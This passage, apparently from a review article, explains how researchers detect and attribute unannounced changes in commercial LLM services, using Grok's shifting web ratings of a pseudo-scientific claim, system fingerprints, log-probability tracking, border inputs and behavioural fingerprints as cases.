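The later API tests suggest that the router may have caused the jump instead. In late November, the smaller model Grok 4 Fast rated the claim at exactly 70 in all 20 API runs, while Grok 4 averaged 24.2. The web rating of 71.0 was therefore much closer to Grok 4 Fast's rating than to that of Grok 4, the model the researchers thought they were testing. They would have seen a jump like this if xAI had started sending free web users to Grok 4 Fast. Scarso and colleagues call the event a silent patch and say they don't know how it worked.

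A change in sampling alone is less plausible. Lowering the temperature would make the answers more uniform, which fits the fall in the standard deviation on the web from 30.6 to 2.0. But with the same weights and prompt, it should also have moved the web ratings towards 25, which is about what the API gave at temperature zero.

The first test might also have taken place during a rollout, with some requests going to the old system and some to the new one. If the old system always gave 24.8 and the new one 71.0, sending 18% of requests to the new one would produce the observed average of 33.2. But the standard deviation would then be only about 18, and there would be no ratings of 10 or 92. Something else must have been varying in October. Separate results for the two accounts might have helped show what it was, but the published averages combine them.

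### What the controls add, and where the study is weak

In February the web average was 5.5 because Grok 4.1 Fast rated the claim at 0 in 13 of 15 runs and at 40 and 42 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, partly because in one run the model answered 40 and then added a 0. The controls count against a general breakdown, because Grok's web interface still gave natural selection an average of at least 95. A new filter or an instruction about racial claims would also produce zeros for this statement without changing the control ratings. Asking about pseudo-science with no ethnic content would help distinguish a breakdown from a filter or instruction.

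These controls can reveal only large problems, because their correct ratings are at the two ends of the scale. If an update made Grok rate every doubtful claim 20 points higher, the statement about natural selection would still be rated near 100. Adding a few statements with expected ratings near 50 would reveal such a shift.

The study's main weakness is that it depends on one target statement. Twenty identical API answers show that the rating is repeatable, but Grok might rate a paraphrase or another pseudo-scientific claim differently. The web samples were small, and the first two tests were exploratory, with fewer models and runs. The API ran at temperature zero, and nobody outside xAI knows what setting the web interface used. A constant difference in settings could explain a constant gap between the interfaces, but not, by itself, why the gap grew by 37.8 points.

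Another result is a reason for caution about the early tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash's API rating fell from 63.3 in the first test to 40.0 in the third, under the same version name. Either Google changed something, or the researchers changed their procedure after the exploratory phase. A change in procedure is less of a concern for Grok 4, whose API ratings stayed between 24 and 25 in all four tests.

Averages can also hide refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 declined to rate the claim in all 15 web runs in November but rated it 25 in every API run. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs, and its published average covers only the other 14. If a model began refusing in runs where it would otherwise have given high ratings, its average would fall even though none of its remaining ratings had changed, so researchers should track refusals separately.

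### Daily tests

Scarso and colleagues could date the jump only to the days between November 3 and 8. More frequent tests narrow such intervals and catch changes that soon disappear. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations through their consumer interfaces twice a day for 30 days, starting on September 13, 2026. The chatbots scored the same 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms each time. Vasilyev found three changes:

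| Chatbot | What changed | Known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On six days it said its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were 16% longer | None |
| Mistral | From September 27 its average confidence in its scores of the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | The account's move to a new interface |
| Claude Opus 5 | On five days between September 15 and 21 its scores moved towards neutral | None |

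Monthly snapshots could easily have missed both Claude episodes. Sonnet returned to its usual behavior for one day, September 22, before changing again. A model's statements about its training data are unreliable evidence of its identity, but here they changed on the same days as the writing style, which suggests that a different system was answering.

The cause of the Mistral change is known because the company's release notes describe a phased migration of accounts that began on September 14. Vasilyev had only one account, so the evidence is a before-and-after comparison. It is a strong one, because confidence was lower on every day after the move than on any day before it. With ten accounts, Vasilyev could have used the migration as a natural experiment, comparing accounts that had moved with those still waiting and checking whether each one's answers changed on the day it moved.

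The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the month, and both effort settings Vasilyev tested shifted together. This suggests the cause was something the two settings shared, which could be the weights, routing or unpublished instructions.

### One name, many configurations

Ristea and Mavroudis call the underlying problem a lack of referential stability. A name is referentially stable if it always leads to the same configuration for a given group of users over a given period. Without this stability, a researcher who fails to reproduce a result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong, the methods differed or the system changed.

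Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's own labels could solve the problem. Some of the company's API responses include a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind the response. They collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026, using one US account that always sent the same prompt with the same settings.

| Model | Date in the name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
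|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 223 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | None | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | November 20, 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |

Model names with dates are supposed to refer to fixed versions, but even the most stable of them had 37 different fingerprints. The account and its requests stayed the same, so the variation must have come from OpenAI.

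The 223 codes don't necessarily mean OpenAI served 223 versions of GPT-4.1, since OpenAI hasn't published exactly what produces a new code. A request might get a new fingerprint but the same answer because it went to a different group of servers, or to one with a newer version of some program. An investigator who treated every new code as a change in behavior would raise an alarm almost constantly. The codes can still help if failures are concentrated under a few of them, but OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and omits it from its newer API.

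### Testing the outputs themselves

To find out whether behavior has changed, researchers need to compare the model's outputs. One very cheap way is to track log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this many times before and after a suspected change, then calculate:

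S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

S is rarely zero, because log probabilities fluctuate with server load and hardware. A permutation test shows how large S can get by chance. It pools all the measurements, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the observed one.

The method can detect one extra training step on a single example. Across many small modifications to five open models, a modified model had a higher S than an unmodified one about 91.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for comparing answers to 100 algebra questions was 87.8%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

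Hourly tests of one unchanged endpoint at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year. To limit false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months, flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Without the companies' records, nobody knows how many of these were false alarms or how many smaller changes the strict threshold missed. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the dated gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints for that model name. Although the two studies covered different periods, their results fit the idea that most new fingerprints come with little change in the output.

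Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. A second method from the same group, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output tokens. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the response. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model always returns the same token.

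If the two tokens are equally likely and a researcher takes three new samples, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, which would look like a broken tie. Ten samples reduce this false-alarm rate to 0.2%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead took three samples a day for each of five prompts and looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all five look broken on the same day for an unchanged model is about 0.1%. They flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days.

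Leshin and colleagues compare whole sets of answers instead. Their behavioral fingerprint, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's codes, consists of short answers to a fixed set of prompts, collected in 800 requests. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers are close together. For each prompt it then calculates an energy distance:

distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

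If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The program adds up the distances for all the prompts, runs a permutation test, and combines the evidence from successive fingerprints while accounting for repeated testing. In trials with hourly fingerprints, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first opportunity. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

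For a model with public weights, researchers can also compare the API with a copy they run themselves. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one API answer per prompt and rank it among many answers from the local copy by how predictable the words are. If both models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across prompts. This test can reveal a difference from the published model that has existed since the API's first day, which a comparison over time can't do.

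Anyone who ran these tests only on the API would probably have missed Grok's jump in November 2025, because the API ratings didn't move. For the same reason, API monitoring can't detect a bad line in the system prompt of a chat app or coding tool.

### From a change to its cause

A permutation test shows that two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't show whether the cause was new weights, a compressed copy of the old ones or different chips, or whether the answers got worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same but the text attached to them changed, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it turned tokens into text.

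The researchers relied on the companies to confirm what had caused the changes. After Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, Parasail's staff confirmed that the company had switched hardware providers when a machine failed. One of the eight changes found with border inputs matched the changelog of another host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. But when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

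Four kinds of company records would close most of the gap. The table applies them to Grok's web interface in November 2025.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Configuration versions, with dates | Did the weights, prompt, router or sampling settings change between November 3 and 8? |
| Rollout dates and shares | Did some users already have the new version in October? |
| Cohort assignments | Which version did each of the two test accounts get? |
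| Failure rates by group | How often did each version endorse pseudo-science for ordinary users? |

A company could provide much of this without publishing its weights or prompts. A code that changed only when the weights or prompts changed would be more useful than OpenAI's fingerprints, especially if it were also included with answers on the web. Researchers would need cohort assignments only for their own accounts, and the company could report failure rates in aggregate, without revealing anything about individual users. It should also report how it defines a failure and how many requests it checked.

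Records would narrow the list of causes, but confirming one still takes an experiment. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to give researchers large-scale, reproducible access to the configurations that consumers use. With access to Grok's old and new configurations, researchers could change one part at a time and see which change raises the rating from about 30 to about 70.

Outsiders would also have to trust that the records are accurate. Ristea and Mavroudis propose attestation, in which protected hardware signs each response along with a code identifying the exact weights and software that produced it. Unless the company controlled the whole attestation system, it couldn't change the configuration without changing the code. Attestation would need new infrastructure and the company's cooperation. It would prove which configuration produced an answer, but researchers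 would still have to test whether that configuration caused the failure.
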